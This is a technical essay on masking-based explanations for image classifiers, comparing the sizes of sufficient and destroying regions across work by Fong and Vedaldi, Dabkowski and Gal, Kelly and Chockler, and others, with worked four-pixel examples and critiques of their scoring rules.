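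Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest one whose removal prevents it. The four-pixel classifier has the same kind of gap between them. It outputs "dog" when $O = v_3 \vee (v_1 \wedge v_2)$ is 1, so its smallest sufficient region is the single pixel $p_3$. But masking $p_3$ alone changes nothing, because $p_1$ and $p_2$ are still visible. If $h_i = 1 - v_i$ is 1 when pixel $i$ is hidden, the classifier loses "dog" exactly when

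$$h_3 \wedge (h_1 \vee h_2) = 1 .$$

Six of the 16 masks meet this condition. The smallest hide two pixels, either $\{p_3, p_1\}$ or $\{p_3, p_2\}$, whereas keeping the prediction requires only one visible pixel.

### The deletion and preservation games

In the other of the two 2017 papers, written in parallel, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, present the two directions as games. A mask $m$ gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 replaces it completely with the fill. $\Phi(x; m)$ is the partly masked image, and $f_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. The deletion game looks for a small region whose masking makes the probability collapse:

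$$\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m)) .$$

The preservation game looks for a small region that keeps the probability high by itself:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x; m)) .$$

$\lVert 1-m \rVert_1$ measures how much the mask hides, and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ measures how much it keeps. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much each pixel counts against the change in the prediction, so neither game has a fixed threshold at which the prediction counts as lost or saved. Suppose the four-pixel classifier gives "dog" a probability of either 1 or 0, and each mask value is also 1 or 0. The deletion game minimizes a value that is $2\lambda$ when the mask hides $\{p_3, p_1\}$ and 1 when it hides nothing, so it finds the destroying region only if $\lambda$ is below 1/2. The preservation game finds $\{p_3\}$ for any $\lambda$ below 1. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the preservation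 game therefore returns $\{p_3\}$, while the deletion game returns an empty region.

Fong and Vedaldi solve the games by gradient descent, changing the mask a little at a time in whichever direction improves the total. They found that this simple version often cheats. In one image the optimisation added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting the pole that it was meant to delete. Both masks lowered the class probability without hiding the object. Their revised deletion objective is

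$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot - \tau); m))\big] .$$

The term with $\nabla m$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. Averaging over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image penalises masks that work only when aligned exactly with particular pixels. Fong and Vedaldi also optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarge it, so it cannot hold fine patterns.

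The main experiments used GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier, with blur as the fill and 300 optimisation steps per image. The search started from the smallest central disc that, when blurred, lowered the score by 99 per cent as much as blurring the whole image would. This starting point probably matters when a photograph contains redundant evidence. In the four-pixel image, hiding any one pixel leaves the score unchanged, so a search that started from the unblurred image would have no basis for choosing which pixel to hide first.

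One of the experiments is already a test of region size. For each heatmap, Fong and Vedaldi kept the pixels above a threshold, drew the tightest rectangle around them, blurred everything inside it and ran the classifier again. If $p_0$ is the original probability, $p_b$ the probability for a fully blurred image and $p$ the probability after blurring the rectangle, the fraction suppressed is

$$\frac{p_0 - p}{p_0 - p_b} .$$

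They tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and recorded the smallest rectangle that suppressed the class by 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent. Their own method produced the smallest rectangles on average at all four levels.

The comparison somewhat favours Fong and Vedaldi's method, because it found its masks by blurring images and minimising the same network's class probability. The rectangle also penalises scattered heatmaps, because a box around two distant specks includes everything between them. In a separate check on 5,000 images, Fong and Vedaldi turned their masks into simple on-off shapes and applied them with a constant colour, noise and blur. The class probability fell quickly under all three, which is some reassurance that the masks' effect doesn't depend on the type of fill.

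The deletion game can expose associations that an outline of the object would miss. In an image labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask selected a spoon, and blurring the spoon suppressed the class more than blurring the jar of sauce did. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that spoons are more common than jars in the training images for that class. They also describe the spoon, a Pekinese's face and the upper half of a truck as "minimally sufficient parts", but the deletion game shows only that hiding the spoon weakens the prediction. The preservation game would test whether the spoon alone can restore it.

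Later authors have used the games to score heatmaps in several ways. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, distinguishes two. One is to find the smallest mask that reaches a target threshold. The other is to compute the area under a curve, which summarises the results over all thresholds and doesn't need a target.

### One mask for both directions

Dabkowski and Gal wanted a region that works in both directions at once. Their objective depends on two probabilities for the class. $p_{\text{kept}}$ is the classifier's output when only the region marked by the mask $m$ is visible, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is its output when only the rest of the photograph is visible. They minimise

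$$-\log p_{\text{kept}} + \lambda_3 \, p_{\text{rest}}^{\,\lambda_4} + \lambda_1 T(m) + \lambda_2 A(m) .$$

The logarithm makes the total large unless the classifier recognises the class from the kept region. The next term penalises any probability the class still has after the fill covers that region. $T(m)$, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, keeps the mask smooth, and $A(m)$, the average mask value, keeps the region small. In the ImageNet experiments, the multiplier $\lambda_3$ is 5 and the exponent $\lambda_4$ is 0.3. The small exponent makes the penalty strict, since a leftover probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.25 before the multiplication by 5.

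This objective rules out the scrap of one seal's face, because hiding it leaves the other seals in view. Dabkowski and Gal remark that Fong and Vedaldi optimised only for the destroying region. That is true of Fong and Vedaldi's experiments, but their paper also defines the preservation game.

Dabkowski and Gal also replaced the search on each image with a second neural network that outputs a mask in one pass. They trained a masking network on 250,000 ImageNet images for each of three classifiers. 30 per cent of the time, they gave the network a false class label and rewarded it only for a small mask, because otherwise it marked the dominant object whatever the label. They also varied the fill at random, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half, so that the network could not adapt its masks to one fill. The trained network produced over a hundred masks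 per second.

Dabkowski and Gal's experiments tested only part of their objective. One test drew a box around each mask and compared it with boxes drawn by people. For GoogLeNet the boxes were wrong in 36.9 per cent of images, against 43.1 per cent for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3 per cent for a fixed box in the centre. Agreement with human-drawn boxes is weak evidence of what the classifier depends on. The other test, a new score based on cropping the image, measures only whether a region is sufficient for the prediction. So Fong and Vedaldi measured how small a region suppresses the class, and Dabkowski and Gal measured how well a small region preserves it. Neither paper compared the two sizes over a set of photographs, which leaves the seals as a single, well-chosen example.

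### Why a destroying region must touch every sufficient region

The sizes of the two kinds of region are related, because every sufficient region shares at least one pixel with every destroying region. Suppose a sufficient region $S$ and a destroying region $D$ had no pixel in common. Masking $D$ would leave all of $S$ visible, so the classifier should still output the same class. But masking $D$ changes the class by definition, which is a contradiction.

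In the four-pixel image, a destroying region has to overlap both $\{p_3\}$ and $\{p_1, p_2\}$, so it must contain $p_3$ and at least one of $p_1$ and $p_2$. This gives $\{p_3, p_1\}$ and $\{p_3, p_2\}$ without checking any masks. If a photograph contains five sufficient regions that don't overlap, a destroying region needs at least five pixels, one from each. By the same reasoning, if there are five destroying regions that don't overlap, every sufficient region must have at least five pixels.

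The proof relies on monotonicity, the property that restoring more pixels never loses the prediction. $S$ was enough for the prediction when everything else was masked, but masking only $D$ leaves much of the rest of the photograph visible too. Kelly and Chockler prove the result for monotonic classifiers and note that it can fail for others, citing their ladybug photograph, in which a few extra pixels changed the prediction from "ladybug" to "adolescent newt".

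To see why that photograph is a counterexample, let $S$ be the region that is sufficient for "ladybug" and $E$ the few extra pixels. Masking everything outside $S$ and $E$ in the full photograph changes the label to "newt", and the masked area shares no pixels with $S$. Dropping unnecessary pixels from that area leaves an inclusion-minimal destroying region that still avoids $S$.

Kelly and Chockler restore the guarantee for all classifiers by requiring a sufficient region to yield the class no matter which other pixels of the photograph are visible. Trying several ordinary fills, such as black and grey, would not be enough, because each test still hides all the other pixels. The converse holds without this requirement. If a set of pixels overlaps every sufficient region, the pixels left after masking it cannot form a sufficient region, so the class must change.

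### Which region is smaller

Either region can be the smaller one. If a classifier needs all of $n$ pixels, its sufficient region has $n$ pixels, and each of those pixels is a destroying region on its own. If any one of the $n$ pixels is enough, each pixel is a sufficient region, and the destroying region has all $n$. The difference is redundancy, which is high in photographs with several instances of an object. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) describes an image labelled "dog" that contains two dogs. A region that covers either dog may be enough to keep the label, but hiding that region leaves the other dog in view.

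*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite pattern from the seals. Its deletion masks were generally sparser than its preservation masks, which it attributes to needing fewer pixels to delete the evidence for a class than to preserve it. That may be true of many photographs with a single object. However, deleting a small region can destroy the prediction even if the evidence wasn't concentrated there. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly and still makes the classifier stop recognizing the cat. Finer masks can exploit more of this fragility, so the region sizes they produce are hard to compare with those from Fong and Vedaldi's smooth masks.

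Lim and colleagues discourage using the deletion score alone for a related reason, namely that a correct destroying region and a completely wrong one can get the same score. Their remedy is a harmonic mean. If $P$ is the preservation score and $D$ the deletion score, where a low $D$ is good, the combined score $R$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{R} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{1 - D}\right).$$

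A heatmap with $P = 0.9$ and $D = 0.9$ gets $R = 0.18$, so a good result in one direction cannot make up for a bad one in the other. This protects against masks that score well by accident. But a heatmap that marks one of the two dogs perfectly is also penalised for leaving out the other, even though the region it marks is sufficient for the prediction. Lim and colleagues intend this, since their objective for producing heatmaps contains a similar penalty, $-\log(1 - f_c((1-m) \odot x))$, for evidence left outside the region. The penalty is unsuitable for someone who only wants to know how small a sufficient region can be.

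### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

The same two ideas now have several sets of names.

| Work | What keeps the prediction | What changes it | When the prediction counts as changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | preservation game | deletion game | probability falls sharply |
| Dabkowski and Gal | smallest sufficient region | smallest destroying region | no confident classification |
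| Lim and colleagues | smallest evidential region | smallest susceptive region | different prediction |
| Kelly and Chockler | sufficient explanation | necessary explanation | different top class |

Kelly and Chockler's versions, from 2025, use the causal model of the previous section. Their sufficient explanation is the one that EXIM1 and EXIM2 define there. For a necessary explanation they replace EXIM1 with a condition on the full photograph:

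- EXN1: $(M, \text{full}) \models [V_{exp} \leftarrow 0](O = 0)$.

In words, masking only these pixels changes the class. A necessary explanation is an inclusion-minimal set that satisfies EXN1, so it is the same as a destroying region. The word "necessary" can mislead, because the individual pixels in the set may not be necessary. For example, $\{p_3, p_1\}$ is a necessary explanation of "dog", but the classifier still predicts "dog" if only one of the two pixels is masked.

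A complete explanation satisfies both EXIM1 and EXN1, and no strict subset of it does. Dabkowski and Gal's objective is similar but uses weighted penalties instead of a yes-or-no test. In the four-pixel image, the complete explanations $\{p_3, p_1\}$ and $\{p_3, p_2\}$ are the same as the destroying regions, but this is not true for every classifier. If a classifier accepted either $p_1$ with $p_2$ or $p_3$ with $p_4$, its sufficient regions and its destroying regions would all have two pixels, but a complete explanation would need three, such as $\{p_1, p_2, p_3\}$.

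Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a set of pixels is a necessary or a complete explanation is co-NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. For necessary explanations, the proof swaps "visible" with "hidden" and "class kept" with "class lost", which turns a question about sufficient regions into one about regions that change the class when hidden. Their software therefore approximates explanations by going through the pixels in order of score, restoring each one in a blank image and masking it in the full photograph. It stops when the classifier assigns the class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second.

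They ran this on three classifiers (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) and three collections of photographs, with a fill value of zero. They used heatmaps from ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM to order the pixels. They report sizes for sufficient explanations and for what they call 1-complete explanations, which must be complete and reproduce the original confidence to four decimal places.

| Heatmap used for the order | Sufficient explanation, share of image | 1-complete explanation, share of image |
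|---|---|---|
| ReX | about 4% | about 53% |
| LIME | about 14% | about 54% |
| Grad-CAM | about 5% on ResNet50, about 61% on Swin_t | about 59% |

Much of the 53 per cent figure probably comes from requiring an exact match in confidence, so its gap from the 4 per cent figure doesn't measure the difference between keeping a prediction and destroying it. In the washbasin photograph, a complete explanation already had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the 0.6 of the whole image. The software then had to add pixels that *lowered* the confidence until it matched, and ended up with 82 per cent of the image. Under such a strict requirement, a good ordering of pixels also makes little difference to the result, which may be why three heatmap methods that differ so much on sufficient explanations look nearly alike on 1-complete ones. The results also vary widely between images, with a standard deviation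 for ReX of more than a quarter of the image.

The top class can also change only slightly. When Kelly and Chockler masked the complete explanation of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 classified the image as "guenon", another monkey. The ladybug became "leaf beetle", and the washbasin became "toilet seat". In the monkey photograph, the network seems to have used the masked pixels, around the muzzle, to tell one species from another, and plenty of evidence for "monkey" remained. Under Dabkowski and Gal's wording, a destroying region has to prevent a confident classification, so a region that changes the prediction from one monkey to another with high confidence might not count.

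Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, offer some evidence that the larger regions contain useful extra information. They took brain scans and skin images that a classifier had labelled healthy, and looked for the smallest edit that would change the label to diseased. For each image, they found the most similar diseased one and took the pixel values from its explanation. They then moved the pixels in a small patch of the healthy image towards those values until the label changed. Complete explanations did better than sufficient ones when the edited image had to stay close to the original. On the brain scans, edits based on complete explanations changed the label in 85 per cent of cases within a tight limit on visible difference.

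However, the result may simply be due to the size of the explanation. The procedure uses the explanation's position only to decide where to place the patch. Otherwise it keeps only a sorted list of the pixel values, so a larger explanation usually gives it more values to choose from. An equally large random sample of pixels from the diseased image would have been a useful control. Kelly and colleagues also note that explanations based on masking suit the label "no tumour" badly, because there is nothing in the image to locate.

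### Occlusion and the assumption of one decisive region

Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, claim that the occlusion score, the fall in class probability when a mask covers a region, follows from the causal theory. If $p$ is the original probability and $q$ the probability after masking a region, their first proposition gives the region's degree of responsibility as

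$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{p} .$$

The derivation starts from the 2004 definition $r = 1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of other pixels that must be masked before the one in question makes a difference. Valois and colleagues then assume that every image has a region $S$ with two properties. Keeping only $S$ leaves the probability unchanged, and masking $S$ reduces it to zero. They write this as an equivalence, so that a region has one property exactly when it has the other. From this they argue that $k$ should be 0 when the mask covers the cause and infinite when it covers something irrelevant. They choose $k = q/(p-q)$, which behaves that way, and substituting it gives

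$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{q}{p-q}} = \frac{p-q}{p} = 1 - \frac{q}{p} .$$

A region with both properties often exists. In the four-pixel example, $\{p_3, p_1\}$ is one, and the whole image is another if the classifier gives the class zero probability on a blank image. The equivalence is a much stronger claim, and the four-pixel classifier violates it, because the "dog" prediction survives both keeping only $p_3$ and masking $p_3$. Valois and colleagues define an explanation as the smallest set of pixels that maintains the output. Here that set is $\{p_3\}$, so the assumption fails for the region they call the explanation.

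The formula then gives wrong answers. Masking $p_3$ alone gives $q = p$ and so $r = 0$, the same as for the irrelevant pixel $p_4$, and so does masking $p_1$ or $p_2$ alone. But $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ each have responsibility 1/2 by the definition that the derivation starts from. An occlusion heatmap made with one-pixel masks would be blank for an image that the classifier confidently labels "dog". Larger masks help: if we mask each of the six possible pairs of pixels, only $\{p_3, p_1\}$ and $\{p_3, p_2\}$ change the prediction, so $p_3$ gets a total score twice that of $p_1$ or $p_2$, and $p_4$ gets zero. However, no fixed mask size is large enough for every photograph, as the two dogs show.

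The same appendix includes the caveat that an explanation may not be unique, because an image can contain symmetries or repetitions. If two of the explanations don't overlap, masking one normally leaves the other still sufficient for the prediction, so the assumed equivalence no longer holds.

Even where the equivalence holds, it does not imply this formula. The function $k = 2q/(p-q)$ is also 0 when the mask covers the cause and infinite when masking has no effect. If masking halves the probability, this function gives a responsibility of 1/3, whereas Valois and colleagues' choice gives 1/2. Their formula also works only if masking never raises the probability, but Fong and Vedaldi found that blurring a truck's rear bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. The formula would give the bumper a responsibility of about $-0.19$ on a scale that is supposed to run from 0 to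 1.

The relative fall in probability under occlusion is still a reasonable basis for a heatmap, and people used it long before anyone connected it with responsibility. Valois and colleagues' own method instead measures the change in the feature vector over many altered copies of the image, and its test results do not depend on the proof. But the assumption obscures a mismatch between how they build a heatmap and how they judge it. Their method starts from a visible image and scores a region by what happens when a mask hides it. Their new measure of quality, the minimal-size score, starts from an empty image and counts how many pixels must be restored to bring the prediction back. This difference wouldn't matter if one region were always both sufficient and indispensable. When the evidence is redundant, however, a heatmap can rank pixels well by the effect of removing them and still need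 a large part of the image to restore the prediction.

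## Turning a heatmap into a region size

A heatmap ranks pixels but does not give a cut-off between important and unimportant ones. Valois and colleagues find a cut-off by experiment. They copy pixels from a photograph into a blank image, in the heatmap's order, until the network responds as it did to the full photograph. Their minimal-size score is the fraction of the photograph they have to copy. A lower score is better, because a good heatmap should rank the important pixels first.

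### Restoring pixels until the features match

The calculation needs a photograph $x$, a heatmap for it, and access to the network's feature vector, written here as $f$. It has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels by heatmap score, highest first.
2. Start with an image whose pixel values are all zero.
3. Copy the next batch of pixels in the ranking from the photograph into this image.
4. Run the network and compare the new feature vector with that of the full photograph. If they differ by more than a fixed tolerance $\delta$, go back to step 3.
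5. Otherwise stop, and report the number of restored pixels divided by the number of pixels in the image.

If $S$ is the restored region at the end, the score is

$$s_{\min} = \frac{|S|}{|x|}, \qquad \text{with } f(S) \approx f(x).$$

Valois and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 pixels each), 32 steps and $\delta = 0.01$. If the features match after eight steps, the score is 8/32, or 0.25. Restoring every pixel reproduces the photograph exactly, so the procedure always produces a score, and the worst possible score is 1.

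The paper is ambiguous about what counts as a match. The formula is $\lVert f(S) - f(x) \rVert_1 \le \delta$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ normally means the sum of the absolute differences over all components, but the accompanying text allows each component to differ by up to 0.01. For a vector of 786 numbers, the length that the paper gives for all its networks, the sum rule limits the total difference to 0.01, an average of about 0.000013 per component, while the element-wise rule allows a total of 7.86. (The figure of 786 is puzzling, since ResNet-50's feature vector has 2,048 numbers, which would make the two rules differ even more.) The experiments probably used the element-wise rule, because a network would be unlikely to satisfy the sum rule until nearly the whole photograph was restored, yet two of the methods in the paper have average scores of about a quarter.

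Even under the element-wise rule, a match does not quite guarantee the same prediction. Each class score is a weighted sum of the features, so if every feature is off by at most 0.01, the score is off by at most 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights. With 786 weights that average 0.05 in size, the maximum error is 0.39. If two class scores moved in opposite directions by that amount, the ratio of their probabilities would change by a factor of about 2.2. This could swap the top two classes when their probabilities are close, though the feature errors would rarely combine to produce so large a change.

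The tolerance also depends on the arbitrary scale of the features. Doubling every number in the feature vector and halving every weight in the last layer leaves all the class scores unchanged, but it doubles the differences between feature vectors. The rule becomes twice as strict, so the heatmap's score may go up. This does not affect comparisons of heatmaps for one network, but it makes scores from different networks hard to compare unless the experimenter first scales the vectors to a common length. Valois and colleagues do this when they compute their own heatmaps, but their definition of the score does not include this step.

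The text and the pseudocode also define the batches differently. In the text, the batches come from a contour map of the heatmap, which groups pixels with similar scores, while in the pseudocode the number of restored pixels goes up in regular steps. Unlike regular steps, which depend only on the ranking of the pixels, contours depend on the scores themselves, so squaring all the scores could change the result even though the ranking stays the same. If a few pixels have much higher scores than all the others, evenly spaced contours put nearly the whole image into the last batch. Contours deal better with ties, though. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score, and Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so regular steps often split a group of tied pixels in an arbitrary order, such as from top to bottom.

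Valois and colleagues interpret each pixel's score in a heatmap as the probability that the pixel belongs to the ideal explanation. They also scale the scores to add up to 1. These conventions conflict because the probabilities should add up to the expected number of pixels in the explanation, so a total of 1 would mean that the explanation contains one pixel on average. The mistake is harmless as long as the calculation uses only the ranking of the pixels by score.

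### When the prediction counts as recovered

Chockler and colleagues use the same restoring procedure with a different stopping rule. Their tool ReX restores pixels one at a time and stops as soon as the classifier's top class matches its top class for the full photograph. They also apply this procedure to other methods' heatmaps, since most of those methods do not output a region.

The two rules can give very different sizes for one heatmap. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle "dog". A heatmap for "dog" ranks the dog's pixels first. Under the top-class rule, restoring part of the dog may be enough. Under the feature rule, much of the bicycle may need to be restored too, because the feature vector also depends on what the network detected there. A heatmap that correctly leaves out the bicycle therefore gets a poor score under the feature rule.

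Valois and colleagues consider it an advantage that the minimal-size score does not depend on any class, since it then measures the heatmap and not the model's accuracy. They point out that insertion and deletion curves favour methods built on class probabilities, because the curves measure class probabilities too. By the same reasoning, the minimal-size score favours their method, which builds its heatmaps from changes in the feature vector.

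The feature rule largely avoids a problem with the top-class rule, which gives an empty region whenever the blank image already gets the photograph's label. Valois and colleagues forbid empty regions in their definition of an explanation, but under a top-class rule this would only replace the empty region with an arbitrary pixel. The feature rule compares feature vectors instead, and a blank image and a photograph are unlikely to have nearly equal feature vectors even if they get the same label. However, the feature rule requires access to the inside of the network, while the top-class rule needs only the label, which is all that some commercial systems return.

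Stricter rules on confidence lie between these two. Kelly and Chockler's variant, for example, requires a chosen fraction of the original confidence. Dabkowski and Gal do without a threshold and combine size and confidence in one formula. They draw the tightest rectangle around the highlighted region, crop the photograph to it, stretch the crop to the size that the classifier accepts, and compute

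$$s(a, p) = \log\big(\max(a, 0.05)\big) - \log p ,$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class for the crop. A lower value is better. Above the floor of 0.05, the formula equals $\log(a/p)$, so halving the area exactly makes up for halving the probability. A crop that covers 20 per cent of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores $-1.39$, and so does one that covers 10 per cent with a probability of 0.4.

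Dabkowski and Gal added the floor to prevent instability at very small areas. Without it, a one-pixel crop from a 224-by-224 image would score $-3.9$ if the classifier gave the class a probability of 0.001, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The best possible crop of 5 per cent, with a probability of 1, would score worse, at $-3.0$. With the floor, the one-pixel crop scores $+3.9$.

The floor only partly solves the problem. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin example, the full photograph had a confidence of 0.6, and a small region had 0.04. If a crop of 5 per cent also had a confidence of 0.04, it would score 0.22, which is better than the full photograph's 0.51, even though the classifier barely recognises the crop. Cropping avoids having to choose a fill value, and it avoids the tiny artefacts that a detailed mask can add. But it changes the magnification and often the proportions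 of whatever is in the rectangle, and, like Fong and Vedaldi's rectangle test, it penalises scattered regions.

### Two orderings of four pixels

The four-pixel classifier, which outputs "dog" when $v_3 \vee (v_1 \wedge v_2)$ is true, illustrates what these sizes do and don't measure. The table gives results for three heatmaps under the top-class rule, for restoring pixels to a blank image and for masking them in the full image.

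| Order of the pixels | Restored when "dog" appears | Masked when "dog" disappears |
|---|---|---|
| $p_3, p_4, p_1, p_2$ | 1 | 3 |
| $p_1, p_3, p_2, p_4$ | 2 | 2 |
| $p_3, p_1, p_2, p_4$ | 1 | 2 |

With the order $p_3, p_4, p_1, p_2$, restoring $p_3$ alone brings back "dog". Masking $p_3$ and then the irrelevant $p_4$ leaves the label unchanged, because $p_1$ and $p_2$ are still visible. The label changes only when $p_1$ is masked too. With the order $p_1, p_3, p_2, p_4$, the label returns only after both $p_1$ and $p_3$ are restored, and masking those two pixels removes it. The heatmap with the first order therefore ranks higher when pixels are restored, and the one with the second order ranks higher when they are masked.

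The order $p_3, p_1, p_2, p_4$ gets the lowest possible number in both columns, so neither of these heatmaps is the best available. For some other classifiers, no single order gets the lowest number in both, so a heatmap that is perfect for one test must be imperfect for the other. If "dog" requires either $p_1$ with $p_2$ or $p_3$ with $p_4$, then two pixels are enough to restore the label and two are enough to remove it, but no pair does both. The order $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ restores the label after two pixels and removes it after three, while $p_1, p_3, p_2, p_4$ restores it after three and removes it after two.

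The first and last rows of the table also have the same restoring score, 1/4, although one of these heatmaps ranks the useless pixel $p_4$ second and the other ranks it last. The order of pixels after the stopping point doesn't affect the minimal-size score, so two heatmaps that agree only on the top 5 per cent of pixels can get identical scores.

### An upper limit with an unknown gap

The restoring procedure stops at a region that meets the stopping rule. The smallest such region cannot be larger, so the score is an upper limit on its size. For example, the order $p_1, p_3, p_2, p_4$ gives a limit of 2/4, although the true minimum is 1/4. Nobody knows the true minimum for a real photograph, so a score of 0.25 could mean that the classifier needs a quarter of the image or that the heatmap ranked a small decisive region badly.

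Two heatmaps of the same prediction have the same minimum if the rule and the fill are also the same. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the minimum, so the difference shows exactly how much further one heatmap is from it than the other. Comparisons between heatmaps are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves. This doesn't apply to comparisons between networks, because the minimum may differ from one network to another.

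Redundant evidence is one reason for the gap. Suppose a photograph shows four starfish, and $m$ visible pixels of any one starfish are enough for the label. If a heatmap gives all four equal importance, restoring pixels in its order may alternate between them. In the worst case, $m - 1$ pixels of each starfish are restored before any starfish reaches $m$, and the stopping region has $4(m-1) + 1$ pixels, almost four times the minimum. A heatmap that highlights one starfish and ignores the rest gets the best possible score, though it is arguably less informative.

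A lower limit could narrow the gap. Counting destroying regions that don't overlap would provide one, but only if the classifier were monotonic, and real classifiers are not.

Computing the minimum exactly is impractical. Even the easier problem of checking whether a given region is an explanation, that is, sufficient and inclusion-minimal, is hard. A sufficient region is not an explanation if it contains a smaller sufficient region, and a single run of the classifier can confirm that a proposed smaller region is sufficient. But proving that the original region is an explanation requires ruling out every smaller region inside it, and a region of 1,568 pixels contains about $10^{472}$ of them. Computer scientists call problems with this asymmetry co-NP problems. Chockler and colleagues prove that checking explanations is co-NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in that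 class.

Their proof turns a logical formula $\varphi$ into a toy causal model. The formula's yes-or-no variables stand for pixels, with 1 meaning visible, and the output $O$ is 1 if either $\varphi$ is true or all the variables are 1, but not both. If no assignment of values makes $\varphi$ true, $O$ is 1 only when every pixel is visible, so the set of all pixels is an explanation. If some assignment makes $\varphi$ true, then either a smaller set gives $O = 1$ or the full set doesn't, so the full set is not an explanation. A fast way to check explanations would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be true, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

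This is still easier than deciding actual causation in general. Halpern's definition requires searching for a suitable set $W$ of facts to hold fixed as well as checking that the cause is minimal, and the search adds a second kind of difficulty. The pixel model doesn't need $W$, so only the minimality check remains. That check is easy for a single pixel, even with a real classifier. Chockler and colleagues write that a single pixel has no smaller subsets, which overlooks the empty set, but one extra run on the blank image is enough to check it.

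They also place the computation of a pixel's responsibility in a class called $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log n]}$. This means a fast algorithm could find the answer if it could consult a hypothetical solver for NP problems a small number of times. NP problems are those whose "yes" answers are easy to check. The size of the smallest sufficient region in an image can be found this way. The question "is some region of at most $k$ pixels sufficient?" is an NP problem, since one run of the classifier checks a proposed region, and repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes takes about 16 questions for 50,176 pixels. This fits the remark by Valois and colleagues that computing an explanation is NP-complete.

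The argument is less convincing for the responsibility of a particular pixel. Responsibility depends on the smallest *inclusion-minimal* region that contains the pixel, so the device would have to find a region and also rule out every smaller region inside it. The proof sketch relies on the result about checking one given region and doesn't seem to cover this. The practical conclusion still holds, since the problem is at least as hard as claimed.

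These results all concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier than arbitrary formulas. For a monotonic classifier, checking an explanation would take little compute. If a region contained a smaller sufficient region, removing some single pixel would also leave a sufficient region, so one run per pixel would be enough.

### Confidence that rises and falls

Confidence often both rises and falls as pixels return. Chockler and colleagues give good evidence of this with insertion curves, which divide the confidence at each stage by the confidence for the full photograph. The area under such a curve can exceed 1 only if some partly restored images get a higher confidence than the full photograph, and for ReX the area averaged 1.22 on one collection of photographs. They explain that a good ranking puts the pixels that lower confidence in the class last.

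The top-class rule stops at the first success, even if a few more pixels would change the label again, as in Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph. A more cautious score would report the point after which the label never changes again, but finding it requires continuing to the end of the ranking. The feature rule is unlikely to stop at such a temporary success. However, it also rejects a region that the classifier recognises *more* confidently than the full photograph, because the feature vectors still differ. It then keeps restoring pixels, including those that count against the class, until the confidence falls to its level for the full photograph, so some of the resulting region is there only to lower the confidence.

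The score also depends on how often the procedure checks the rule. With 32 equal steps on a 224-by-224 image, each step adds 1,568 pixels, about 3.1 per cent of the image or a square of roughly 40 by 40 pixels. A heatmap whose first 100 pixels are sufficient and one that needs 1,500 both get a score of 0.031. This matters little when typical scores are around one half, but a good deal for the explanations ReX finds, which average between 3 and 5 per cent of the image and would take up only one or two steps. Averaging over thousands of images doesn't solve the problem. If two methods mostly need less than one step, their averages will be nearly the same however much the true sizes differ.

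Coarse steps can also miss a brief recovery. If the label returns at 400 pixels and disappears at 900, a procedure that first checks the label at 1,568 pixels will miss it. Finer steps produce smaller regions partly because they have better resolution and partly because they give the procedure more chances to stop at a brief recovery. Anyone who compares region sizes from different papers needs to know the step size as well as the rule.

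A few more runs can improve the resolution. After the coarse procedure stops, repeatedly halving the last batch takes at most 11 more runs to find a single pixel at which the rule switches from failing to holding. For a monotonic classifier, halving from the start would find the exact size in about 16 runs, half the number that Valois and colleagues allow. For a real classifier, halving still finds a point where the label comes back, but it may not be the earliest one.

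### How ReX searches for a small region

The minimal-size score starts from an existing heatmap. ReX produces its own heatmap by testing regions of decreasing size and then extracts a region from it. Chockler and colleagues describe the search roughly as follows.

ReX first splits the image at random into four rectangles. It runs the classifier on each of the 14 combinations that show some but not all of the rectangles, with the rest masked. From the combinations that keep the label, it computes a responsibility for each rectangle. By default, it then takes the smallest of these combinations, splits each of its rectangles into four, and repeats the tests. If the classifier needs two rectangles together, ReX keeps one fully visible while it splits the other, then swaps them. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.

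A single search depends heavily on where the random cuts fall. If the decisive part of the photograph is exactly in the middle, cutting the photograph into quarters gives all four equal responsibility, which doesn't show where the decisive part is. ReX therefore repeats the search from 20 random starting partitions, spreads each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels, and adds up the results to make the heatmap. It then restores pixels from the highest heatmap value down until the original label comes back, and returns the restored region.

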